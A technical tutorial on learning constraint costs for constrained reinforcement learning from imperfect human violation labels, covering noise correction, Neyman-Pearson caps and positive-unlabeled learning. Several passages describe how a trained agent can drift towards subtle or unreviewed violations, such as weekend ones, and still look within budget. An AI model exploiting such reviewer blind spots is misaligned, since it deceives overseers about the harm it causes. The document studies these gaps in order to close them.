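# Learning Constraint Costs from Noisy, Sparse or Delayed Human Violation Labels

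## Constrained learning and the labels it depends on

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an AI system to do a task as well as it can while keeping a measured kind of harm below a stated limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The constrained version adds a second score for harm, and the limit applies to that score. Sometimes an engineer can write a formula for the harm. Often nobody can, so developers ask people to look at what the system did and report whether it broke the rule. A model trained on those reports then replaces the formula. But people miss violations, raise false alarms, disagree with one another and report late, and these problems all affect the harm score that the limit applies to.

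### Policies, rewards, costs and budgets

At each step the system, or agent, is in some state $s$ and takes some action $a$. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run is called an episode or trajectory. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures how well a step served the task. The cost $c(s,a)$ measures how far the step broke the rule, and the budget $d$ is the most cost the policy may incur on average. *ActSafe* (2024), a paper on safe exploration, gives a robot navigation example in which the reward is higher the closer the robot is to its destination, and each collision with an obstacle has a cost of 1.

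The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Up to the choice of letters, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, write its objective like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

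Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes $\tau$ that the policy produces, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. We write $J_r(\pi)$ for the average reward on the left and $J_c(\pi)$ for the average cost on the right.

The budget applies to an average over episodes. It doesn't cap the cost at every state, a point that *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) makes explicit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, draw the consequence: with a budget above zero, the agent may visit a state whose cost is far over the budget, so long as it gets there rarely. They call such a constraint soft. It becomes hard when the budget equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which most work sets at zero. (Other formulations bound the chance of a bad episode, or the cost of the worst few.)

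To solve a CMDP, most methods fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost that changes during training. The result is the Lagrangian, here in the form that *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward $r-\lambda c$, so existing algorithms carry over. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, use the update

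$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\alpha\,(\hat{C}-d)\big)$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost measured on a batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size. When measured cost exceeds the budget, the difference is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so that each unit of cost takes more off the adjusted reward in the next round of training. When measured cost is under the budget, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and the agent can chase reward more freely.

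Only measured cost enters the update to $\lambda$. If the cost function returns zero for a harmful step, the update treats that step as harmless.

A policy can exceed its budget even when the cost function is correct. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so the cost tends to swing around the budget, as *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* notes. In one test by Low and colleagues, a simulated robot had to circle inside a boundary with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm of this family, averaged 29.1 even though it had access to the true cost. So some overshoot comes from the optimiser rather than from bad labels.

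### Why the cost stands apart from the reward

A designer could avoid the multiplier by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation and training as usual. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives three reasons against this when a requirement is non-negotiable.

One is mathematical. They minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit between 0 and 1. If they replace the limit with a penalty on $\sin x$, every penalty weight below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 drives $\sin x$ to zero, which makes the objective worse than it needs to be. At exactly 1 the two extremes tie, so no weight gives a solution at the limit. This can't happen when the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but neural network training seldom is.

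Their next reason is practical, since a penalty weight doesn't specify the desired level and developers have to search for a weight that achieves it. In a test where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven full training runs. Another reason is accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the rule, as raising the budget does, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning. A language model that must give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for some extra helpfulness, without anyone having written that trade down.

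*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from visual input, supports the practical complaint. An agent trained with a fixed penalty and an arbitrary weight of 1 did very well on some levels. But its behaviour was highly sensitive to that weight, and even extensive tuning gave no way to meet a preset budget. Ramirez and colleagues don't extend their case to soft preferences, where a penalty may well be better. They also acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data.

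When people supply the cost, keeping it separate from the reward also lets developers leave a good reward unchanged and reuse what they have learned about harm. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learned a cost function while training a simple simulated robot, then used it unchanged to train a four-legged one on the same circling task. The second robot broke the rule on 0.18% of its steps, against 0.63% for a robot trained with the true cost, but it also earned less reward (2.00 against 2.69). These figures are averages over three training runs, so they show little more than that reuse is possible.

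### When nobody can write the cost down

Many costs don't need to be learned. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, builds its costs from formulas that give 1 whenever, for instance, the agent exceeds a speed limit or leaves the permitted region, which can be checked by comparing a sensor reading with a threshold.

Writing the cost function by hand stops being practical in driving. Chirra and colleagues point out that the reward is easy to specify, since travel time is enough. The cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, account for every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene, and settle judgments on which people differ. Even if a designer managed to write such a function, it might require too much computation in a realistic simulator.

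Low and colleagues consider a measurable cost, the time a car spends outside its lane. Swerving out of the lane at low speed to avoid a pothole or an animal may be the right thing to do, but not on a clear road at high speed, or in bad weather. The right cost and tolerance therefore depend on circumstances, and a more elaborate formula can have unintended consequences of its own. A person watching the drive may still be able to say whether it stayed within acceptable bounds.

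Papers differ in how much has to be learned. Chirra and colleagues assume that the budget is known and only the cost function is unknown, reasoning that a limit on acceptable risk usually exists in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost and the threshold as unknown, as do Low and colleagues. A known budget is useful only if the learned cost is in the same units, and a cost function that undercounts violations in effect changes the units.

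### Forms of label

The most informative labels record whether the action at each step broke the rule in that state. This labeling also takes the most effort, and Gelo and colleagues call it intractable for large collections of recorded episodes. Labels that take less effort all lose some information about where the violation occurred.

A segment label covers a run of consecutive steps. In the scheme of Chirra and colleagues, the reviewer watches the whole episode, then goes through it segment by segment and marks a segment as a violation if it contains even one unsafe state. They chose this rule because reviewers are likely to be less consistent if they have to count unsafe states or judge by overall impression. Longer segments require fewer labels, but segments can be too long to be useful. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labeled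 a violation. Nothing can be learned from identical labels, so they used single steps instead.

A whole-episode label is one yes or no for the entire run. Papers define an unsafe episode in two ways. Gelo and colleagues call an episode unsafe if it contains an unsafe step, while *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a method for choosing safe training data, calls it unsafe if its summed cost exceeds the budget. If the budget is five, an episode with two small infractions that total less than five is a violation under the first definition but acceptable under the second. Checkpoint labels fall between segment labels and whole-episode labels, and record whether a violation has happened so far. In an example from Low and colleagues, an episode is clean up to step 20 and in violation by step 40, so the first violation came between steps 21 and 40. In several of their tasks they supplied a label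 every 20 steps, so a 500-step episode needed 25 labels instead of 500.

A supervisor gives a stop signal by halting the agent. Unlike a whole-episode label, a stop signal has a timestamp, but this marks when the agent was halted, and the action that caused the trouble may have come well before. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), who learn rewards from several kinds of feedback at once in *MAVRL*, add that a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. They treat an episode that ends without a stop as censored, meaning that a stop might have followed if observation had continued. When someone reports a violation after the episode, the delay can be much longer. For example, a customer might complain a week after the agent placed the wrong order, and until then the episode looks the same as an acceptable one.

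An expert demonstrates the task while respecting the rule, and the learner infers what the expert was avoiding. The demonstrations don't judge anything the agent itself did. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies a recent version in which the learner can see the reward but not the costs. Demonstrations cover only situations the expert encountered, and they aren't always available. Chirra and colleagues observe that a person can't easily demonstrate a task for a robot arm built quite differently from a human one.

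Whatever their form, the labels can go wrong in five ways:

- Missed violations: a reviewer passes something that broke the rule.
- False alarms: a reviewer flags something acceptable.
- Disagreement: two reviewers label the same episode differently, through carelessness or because they understand the rule differently.
- Coarse labels: one label covers many steps, and the harmless steps share it with the harmful one.
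- Delay: the report arrives long after the act, or after the developers have stopped collecting reports.

Human reviewers miss violations in practice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the recorded steps of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual wordy record, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A reviewer's confidence may therefore not indicate that a label is accurate.

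Much of the experimental work on learned costs doesn't involve human reviewers. Chirra and colleagues generated their feedback with a script that read the true cost, and say that real feedback would be noisier. *Certified Safety Curation* uses the benchmark's own cost function as its labeler, to test the algorithm without labeler error. Gelo and colleagues added errors, moving stop signals by up to 15 steps in one test and reversing the labels of a random 20% of episodes in another, but people don't err at random. Low and colleagues ran a small study with a human labeler, who judged whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps, a violation with very little ambiguity.

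### Ten thousand episodes and 295 flags

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 episodes, of which 500 break the intended rule ($y=1$) and 9,500 do not ($y=0$). Reviewers either flag each episode as a violation ($s=1$) or let it pass ($s=0$). They flag 200 of the 500 violations and, by mistake, 95 of the 9,500 acceptable episodes.

| | Flagged ($s=1$) | Not flagged ($s=0$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation ($y=1$) | 200 | 300 | 500 |
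| Acceptable ($y=0$) | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 295 | 9,705 | 10,000 |

The true share of violations, called the prevalence, is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The reviewers' recall $r$, the share of violations that they flag, is 200 out of 500, or 40%. (Where the context makes it clear, $r$ also stands for reward.) Their false-alarm rate $f$, the share of acceptable episodes that they flag, is 95 out of 9,500, or 1%. About two flags in three are correct, so a manager who spot-checked the flags might well conclude that the reviewers were doing a decent job.

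Suppose the budget is a violation rate of 3%. In CMDP terms, each violating episode costs 1, there is no discounting, and $d=0.03$. The flag rate is 295 out of 10,000, or 2.95%, so the agent appears to be within budget, but it actually breaks the rule in 5% of episodes. With a step size of 1, a multiplier update based on the flag rate lowers $\lambda$, the penalty weight on violations, by 0.0005 (or leaves it at zero if it was already there). The true rate would have raised $\lambda$ by 0.02, because the agent is two percentage points over budget.

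More data of the same kind won't help. If the agent ran a million episodes and the reviewers worked as before, the flag rate would still be about 2.95%, only measured more precisely. The operator of a real agent also can't detect the problem from the flag rate, because they have only the bottom row of the table, 295 episodes flagged and 9,705 not.

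## How missed violations and false alarms bias a learned cost

The operator in the example knows that reviewers flagged 295 of 10,000 episodes and wants to know how many episodes broke the rule. To get from one number to the other, the operator needs a noise model, meaning an account of how often reviewers flag violations and how often they flag acceptable episodes. Given a noise model and good values for its error rates, the true violation rate follows from a line of algebra. Training a cost function on the flags is harder, because it has to score individual cases. (Here $r$ always means recall, not reward.)

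### Three noise models

Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance $e$ of being wrong. Reviewers then miss a share $e$ of violations and wrongly flag the same share of acceptable episodes. This kind of noise does surprisingly little damage. Suppose a classifier is wrong about the truth in a share $R$ of cases. It disagrees with the noisy label when it is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

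$$R(1-e)+(1-R)e \;=\; e+(1-2e)R.$$

If $e$ is below one half, disagreement with the noisy labels rises with $R$, so the classifier that agrees best with those labels also makes the fewest true errors. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this preservation of the ordering of hypotheses. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the training labels in a synthetic dataset, and an ordinary support vector machine still reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 90.8% when trained on clean labels.

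Symmetric noise can't describe the running example. Of the 10,000 labels, 395 (3.95%) are wrong. If every label had a 3.95% chance of being wrong, even an agent that never broke the rule would be flagged in 3.95% of its episodes, but the reviewers flagged only 2.95% of episodes.

Most correction methods assume class-conditional noise, in which reviewers flag each violation with probability $r$ and each acceptable episode with probability $f$, regardless of the episode's other features. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missed violations without false alarms ($f=0$) as a special case of this model.

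Under case-dependent noise (called "instance-dependent" in the literature), both rates can vary with the case $x$, so they are written $r(x)$ and $f(x)$. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the two simpler models ignore the properties of individual examples. For example, a reviewer who would certainly notice that an agent deleted a folder may overlook a wrong digit in a form.

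### From the flag rate to the violation rate

Write $p$ for the prevalence and $q$ for the flag rate. Under class-conditional noise, flags come from violations that reviewers catch and from acceptable episodes that they flag by mistake:

$$q = r\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

In the example $q=0.0295$, $r=0.4$ and $f=0.01$. The correction gives $0.0195/0.39=0.05$, the true 5%. But it is only as good as the error rates that the operator puts in:

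| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 5.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 7.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.5% |

An operator who overestimates the reviewers' recall by half still finds the agent slightly over its 3% budget, but an error of one percentage point in $f$ is enough to make the agent appear under budget. When violations are rare, almost every episode could produce a false alarm, so the estimate depends heavily on $f$. For small errors, a mistake in $f$ changes the corrected rate $(1-p)/p$ times as much as an equal mistake in $r$, which is 19 times as much at a prevalence of 5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate accurately is therefore more important in an audit than measuring recall accurately.

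The correction also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by $r-f$. With 10,000 episodes, the flag rate has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. Dividing by 0.39 gives a standard error of 0.43 points for the corrected violation rate, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 4.1% to 5.9%. If the reviewers' recall were only 5%, with the same false-alarm rate, the divisor would be 0.04, the corrected rate's standard error would be 2.7 points, and the interval would run from below zero to above 10%. When $r$ equals $f$, reviewers flag violations and acceptable episodes equally often, so the flags give no information about the rule.

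### How each error changes the budget

Developers who skip the correction and apply the budget $d$ to the flag rate are enforcing a different budget from the one they chose. Requiring $q\le d$ amounts to requiring

$$p\le\frac{d-f}{r-f}.$$

With the example's numbers, a 3% budget on flags allows a true violation rate of 5.1%, so the agent at 5% is within the limit its developers actually enforce.

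Missed violations loosen the constraint. With a recall of 40% and no false alarms, a flag budget of 3% of episodes would allow violations in 7.5% of episodes. False alarms tighten the constraint. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the agent could break the rule in only 2.0% of episodes, so it would have to give up some reward to be safer than required. If reviewers wrongly flagged 4% of acceptable episodes, even an agent that never broke the rule would exceed the budget. The penalty weight $\lambda$ would keep rising, and the agent would keep giving up reward without ever satisfying the constraint. A hard constraint, which has a budget of zero, has this problem at any false-alarm rate above zero.

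In the running example, missed violations and false alarms partly cancel. If a manager rechecks every flag and removes the 95 false ones, the labels become more accurate, but the flag rate drops to 2%, further from the true 5%, and the penalty falls faster. Checking flags without also looking for missed violations therefore makes this constraint looser.

### Training a cost function on noisy flags

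A corrected rate describes a batch of episodes. The agent's training needs a cost for each one. Let $g(x)$ be the true probability that case $x$ is a violation. Under class-conditional noise, the probability that a reviewer flags it is

$$f+(r-f)\,g(x).$$

A network trained on flags as if they were true labels learns this quantity instead of $g(x)$. In the example, it gives a clear violation a score of 0.4 and a clearly acceptable episode a score of 0.01. If the score is used directly as the cost, the cost of the violation is 60% too low.

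Turning the scores into yes-or-no judgments at the usual threshold of 0.5 is worse, because no score exceeds 0.4, so the classifier never reports a violation. More training to match the reviewers' flags wouldn't fix this, because labeling every episode acceptable contradicts the flags on 295 episodes, while labeling every episode correctly contradicts them on 395.

Moving the threshold is enough to correct yes-or-no decisions about violations. Natarajan and colleagues show that a threshold of 0.5 on the true probability corresponds to $(r+f)/2$ on the flag probability, or 0.205 here. The ranking of cases needs no correction. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) also reports, for telescope data, that a good scoring function can be learned directly from the noisy labels and that only the threshold is difficult to set. A cost that has to be in the budget's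 units must also be rescaled by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $r-f$.

Rescaling afterwards relies on the network having estimated the flag probabilities accurately. Other methods put the correction into the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss for a given prediction if the case is a violation, and $\ell_0$ the loss if it is acceptable. Natarajan and colleagues look for two replacement losses, $\tilde\ell_1$ for flagged cases and $\tilde\ell_0$ for unflagged ones, that give the right answer on average over the reviewers' errors. In terms of recall and false alarms, they need

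$$r\,\tilde\ell_1+(1-r)\,\tilde\ell_0=\ell_1, \qquad f\,\tilde\ell_1+(1-f)\,\tilde\ell_0=\ell_0.$$

The left equation covers violations, which reviewers flag with probability $r$, and the right one covers acceptable cases. Multiplying the left equation by $1-f$ and the right one by $1-r$, then subtracting, removes $\tilde\ell_0$. A similar step removes $\tilde\ell_1$. The solutions are

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-f)\,\ell_1-(1-r)\,\ell_0}{r-f}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{r\,\ell_0-f\,\ell_1}{r-f}.$$

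Because the replacements satisfy both equations, the expected corrected loss equals the clean loss for every case and every prediction. In the example, a flagged episode contributes $2.54\,\ell_1-1.54\,\ell_0$, and an unflagged one contributes $1.03\,\ell_0-0.03\,\ell_1$. The large weight on flagged episodes compensates for the violations that reviewers missed, and the negative terms cancel the resulting errors on average.

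Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this backward correction and extend it to any number of classes. They also give a forward correction, which leaves the labels' loss alone and adds the noise to the prediction. It uses a noise matrix whose rows are the true classes (acceptable, then violation) and whose columns are the labels (no flag, then flag):

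$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-f & f\\ 1-r & r\end{pmatrix}$$

If the network predicts a violation with probability $\hat g(x)$, the matrix converts this to a predicted flag probability of $f+(r-f)\,\hat g(x)$, which training compares with the actual flag. With a standard loss such as log loss, the best possible fit predicts the true flag probability, which happens only when $\hat g(x)=g(x)$. This guarantee is weaker than the backward correction's because it covers only the best-fitting model, but the method avoids dividing by $r-f$ in the loss.

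Both guarantees apply to averages over unlimited data. In a finite sample, backward correction has a weakness because $\ell_0$ enters the loss of a flagged episode with a minus sign and grows without limit as the score approaches 1. A flexible network can therefore push its training loss towards minus infinity by driving the scores of flagged episodes, including the 95 false alarms, towards 1. With enough similar unflagged episodes, the loss would penalise this, but a large network can often distinguish the flagged ones by irrelevant details.

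Learning from noisy labels also takes more data. Natarajan and colleagues bound the error from training on a finite sample, and one term in their bound is multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the correction's weights. This factor is 1 with clean labels and about 4.1 in the example. For linear models, the term is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so making it as small as it would be with clean labels takes about 17 times as many episodes. Because this figure comes from an upper bound, the actual increase may be smaller.

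Forward correction can overfit too. Noisy labels set a minimum expected loss, and *Label Noise* (2023) stops the training loss from going below it. In the running example, even a perfect classifier would have an average forward-corrected log loss of about 0.087, because nothing in an episode reveals whether a reviewer will make a mistake. If the training loss is clearly lower, the network has probably memorised the reviewers' mistakes.

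In a test close to the situation here, Patrini and colleagues took film reviews labeled positive or negative and flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other, which corresponds to a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Without correction, one of their networks classified 58.1% of test reviews correctly, compared with 86.7% when they added no noise. With the true noise matrix, backward correction raised accuracy to 82.1% and forward correction to 80.9%. With a matrix estimated from the noisy data, backward correction reached 77.0% and forward correction 73.0%. Forward correction did better in most of their other experiments. They suggest that backward correction may do worse because inverting the noise matrix causes numerical problems, or because it changes the loss so drastically that training becomes harder. On a task with 100 image classes and heavy noise, forward correction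 reached 68.4% with the true matrix but only 15.9% with an estimated one, slightly worse than no correction.

A classifier can be accurate and still give a wrong violation rate, which matters when a budget limits violations. When Natarajan and colleagues gave their methods noise rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy on six standard datasets mostly stayed close to what the correct rates gave. In the running example, though, an error of 0.2 in recall moved the estimated violation rate from 5% to 3.3%. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) finds that when there are many features relative to the number of examples, a correction tuned for test accuracy beats the unbiased one. The resulting classifier may sort cases better, but its average output need not match the true violation rate.

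### Capping the share of violations that a classifier misses

Some developers want a guarantee about the classifier itself, for instance that it misses at most 5% of violations. Neyman-Pearson classification is designed to give this guarantee by capping the rate of the more serious error and making the other error as rare as possible within that cap. The standard algorithm sets aside some known violations, scores them, and chooses a threshold that catches enough of them for the cap to hold with high probability.

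Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, studied what happens when some cases labelled as violations are false alarms. In one of their examples, violations have scores around 0 and acceptable cases around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier reports a violation when the score is below a threshold. Only 85% of the cases labelled as violations are real violations. With clean labels and ample data, a classifier set to catch 95% of violations would use a threshold of 1.64 and wrongly report 36% of acceptable cases. With the noisy labels, catching 95% of the labelled violations requires a threshold of 2.52, because the classifier must also catch most of the false alarms. It then misses only 0.6% of real violations but wrongly reports about 70% of acceptable cases.

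So ignoring the noise kept the proportion under the cap but produced many false reports. In the running example, ignoring the noise let the agent go over budget because a budget counts all violations, and the missed ones make that count too low. The cap instead applies to a proportion estimated from flagged cases alone. If the missed violations resemble the flagged ones, leaving them out doesn't change the proportion.

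The adjusted algorithm estimates how far the apparent miss rate exceeds the true one and lowers the threshold accordingly. Let $m_0$ be the share of flagged cases that are violations, and $m_1$ the share of unflagged cases that are. For a threshold $c$, the gap is

$$\frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\,\big(\tilde F_0(c)-\tilde F_1(c)\big),$$

where $\tilde F_0(c)$ and $\tilde F_1(c)$ are the shares of flagged and unflagged cases with scores at or below $c$. Developers can read both shares off the noisy data, but they have to supply $m_0$ and $m_1$.

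Yao and colleagues simulated 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged cases, with 5% of each group mislabeled. They capped the share of violations missed at 10% and accepted a 10% chance of exceeding that cap. Over 1,000 repetitions, the standard algorithm never exceeded the cap but wrongly reported 26.8% of acceptable cases. The algorithm adjusted for label errors exceeded the cap in 8.7% of repetitions, within the accepted 10%, and wrongly reported 20.1% of acceptable cases. With 10% of each group mislabeled, the adjustment cut wrong reports from 37.5% to 20.5%. They also tested the adjustment on 4,601 real emails with artificially corrupted labels, this time capping the share of legitimate mail that a filter discards. With random forests as the classifier, it cut the share of spam let through from 15.2% to 12.0%.

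The adjustment is safe only if developers don't overstate the noise. When Yao and colleagues set the algorithm to assume that 7% of labels in each group were wrong, instead of the true 5%, it exceeded the cap in 13.6% of repetitions with 200 cases per group and in 46.2% with 2,000. More data made the failure more frequent because the algorithm settled more precisely on the wrong threshold. When they set the assumed rate to 3%, it exceeded the cap in 0.5% of repetitions with 2,000 cases per group, but produced some extra false reports. Even unbiased estimates of the noise weren't good enough, since they overstate it about as often as they understate it. Backward loss correction, which doesn't take the cap as an input, exceeded it in 99.4% of repetitions with 200 cases per group and 12.7% with 2,000, even when given the true noise levels.

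*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that developers can't determine the noise rates from the flags without further assumptions. Given an explanation that fits the data, one can mix a small share of acceptable cases into its class of supposed violations and adjust the noise rates to match. The distribution of flagged and unflagged cases stays the same, so more data can't distinguish the two explanations. The paper resolves this by assuming that the log-odds of each class are a linear function of chosen features, none of them redundant. The prevalence and the noise rates then have a unique solution, and the reported results are close to those of an oracle method. This approach replaces an assumption about reviewers with one about the shape of the data.

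### When reviewers' errors depend on the case

Zhang et al. and Yao et al. still assume class-dependent noise, and Patrini et al. wrote in 2016 that little was known about case-dependent noise. Recent work gives case-dependent noise more attention. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats it as the better model of real annotation errors and generates it from a classifier's own predictions and uncertainty. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted the same dataset ten times under each kind of noise. Class-dependent noise spread errors evenly over the cases in a class, while case-dependent noise, generated with a language model, repeatedly corrupted the same cases. Models also tended to be more uncertain about the cases that were corrupted most often. If human reviewers also tend to err on the same cases, a second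 reviewer will help less than if their errors were independent.

Class-conditional methods need only one recall and one false-alarm rate, with $r>f$. Theory for case-dependent noise needs a stronger condition. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires, in the terms used here, that $r(x)>f(x)$ for every case. Reviewers who never notice some kind of violation fail this condition, even if their average recall is high.

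Overall recall can hide such a difference in the running example. Suppose 250 of the 500 violations are blatant and 250 are subtle, and reviewers flag 70% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They flag 175 and 25, for the same total of 200 as before, so overall recall is still 40% and the original table doesn't change. But a classifier that catches every blatant violation and no subtle one misses 12.5% of the flagged violations (25 of 200) and half of all violations. The Neyman-Pearson cap no longer protects against missing subtle violations, because the flagged cases no longer resemble the unflagged ones.

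Training can make this worse because the learned cost is lower for violations that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose the agent stops committing blatant violations but commits 500 subtle ones in its next 10,000 episodes. Reviewers flag 50 of them and 95 acceptable episodes, so the flag rate falls to 1.45%. The correction with $r=0.4$ and $f=0.01$ gives an estimated violation rate of about 1.2%, well under budget, although the agent still breaks the rule in 5% of its episodes.

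## Learning from flags when unflagged cases may also be violations

Suppose again that a manager discards the 95 false alarms in the running example. That leaves 200 confirmed violations and 9,800 other episodes, of which 300 are also violations. Nobody has a representative set of episodes that are certainly acceptable. (The manager did clear 95, but each of them looked bad enough to flag, so they are a poor sample of acceptable behaviour and go back into the pile.)

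Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier on confirmed examples of one class, here the violations, and unlabeled examples from both classes. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that a doctor has diagnosed, but the patient may well have a disease that isn't listed.

### Three kinds of silence

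An episode can go unflagged because nobody reviewed it, because a reviewer correctly found no violation, or because a reviewer missed one. If reviewers check a random half of 10,000 episodes and catch 80% of the violations in that half, their recall over all the episodes is 40%.

| | Violations | Acceptable | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reviewed | 250 | 4,750 | 5.0% |
| Reviewed, no flag | 50 | 4,750 | 1.0% |
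| Confirmed flag | 200 | 0 | 100% |

An episode that nobody opened is as likely to be a violation as any episode was before review, while one that a reviewer opened and passed is about one-fifth as likely. With a log of opened episodes, we can tell these two groups apart, but a system that stores only the flags merges them. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. The probability that a disease appears in the record is then the probability of a test multiplied by the probability that the doctor records the result, just as the 40% here is 0.5 times 0.8. Even with a log, finding the 50 missed violations among the 4,750 acceptable episodes that reviewers also passed takes a second, more careful review.

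Reviewers often choose which episodes to review, for instance those that customers complained about. Only these episodes then have labels, a problem known as selective labels, so their violation rate does not generalize to unreviewed ones.

A common shortcut is to treat every unflagged episode as acceptable. Bekker and Davis note that this assumption is obviously false but popular, because it lets developers use standard methods. A network trained this way learns the probability of a flag. With no false alarms left, that probability is

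$$P(s=1\mid x)=r(x)\,g(x),$$

with $g(x)$ and $r(x)$ as in the previous section. PU learning calls $r(x)$, the chance that reviewers flag a particular violation, its propensity. The network fits the product, so it mixes the rule with the reviewers' habits. If reviewers work only on weekdays and the data include the date, the learned cost of a violation at the weekend is zero, and training on that cost leaves the agent free to break the rule every Saturday.

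### When reviewers flag violations completely at random

The simplest way to separate the rule from the habit is to assume that the propensity is the same number $r$ for every violation. The literature calls this "selected completely at random", or SCAR. It would hold if reviewers opened episodes at random and noticed every kind of violation equally often. Elkan and Noto, who formalised the assumption in 2008, derived a simple correction from it:

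$$P(s=1\mid x)=P(y=1,s=1\mid x)=P(y=1\mid x)\,P(s=1\mid y=1,x)=r\,P(y=1\mid x).$$

The first step holds because every confirmed flag is a violation. The second is the definition of conditional probability, and the third is the SCAR assumption. Dividing by $r$ gives

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{r}.$$

So developers can train an ordinary classifier to predict flags and divide its output by the recall. In the example, a flag probability of 0.4 becomes a violation probability of 1, and a flag probability of 0.02 becomes 0.05. This is the class-conditional correction from the previous section with a false-alarm rate of zero. The uncorrected classifier therefore again ranks cases correctly, but the flag probability above which a case is called a violation moves from 0.5 to 0.2.

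### Training without confirmed acceptable cases

It is also possible to put the correction into the training loss. With $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ again the losses for a violation and an acceptable case, the average loss that training should minimise, called the risk, is

$$R=p\,\mathbb{E}_{V}[\ell_1]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{A}[\ell_0],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_V$ is an average over violations and $\mathbb{E}_A$ an average over acceptable cases. Developers can't compute the second average, because they have no sample of acceptable cases. But all cases together are a mixture of the two classes, so

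$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]=p\,\mathbb{E}_{V}[\ell_0]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{A}[\ell_0].$$

Solving this for the part about acceptable cases and putting it into the risk gives the unbiased PU risk, which du Plessis and colleagues developed in 2014 and 2015:

$$R=p\,\mathbb{E}_{V}[\ell_1]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-p\,\mathbb{E}_{V}[\ell_0].$$

The term $p\,\mathbb{E}_V[\ell_1]$ penalises low scores on violations. The term $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]$ penalises high scores on every case, including violations, which should score high. Subtracting $p\,\mathbb{E}_V[\ell_0]$ removes that penalty on violations. Under SCAR the confirmed flags are a random sample of the violations, so an average over the 200 flagged episodes estimates $\mathbb{E}_V$. Each flagged episode then contributes $2.5\,\ell_1-1.5\,\ell_0$ to the total, and each unflagged one contributes $\ell_0$.

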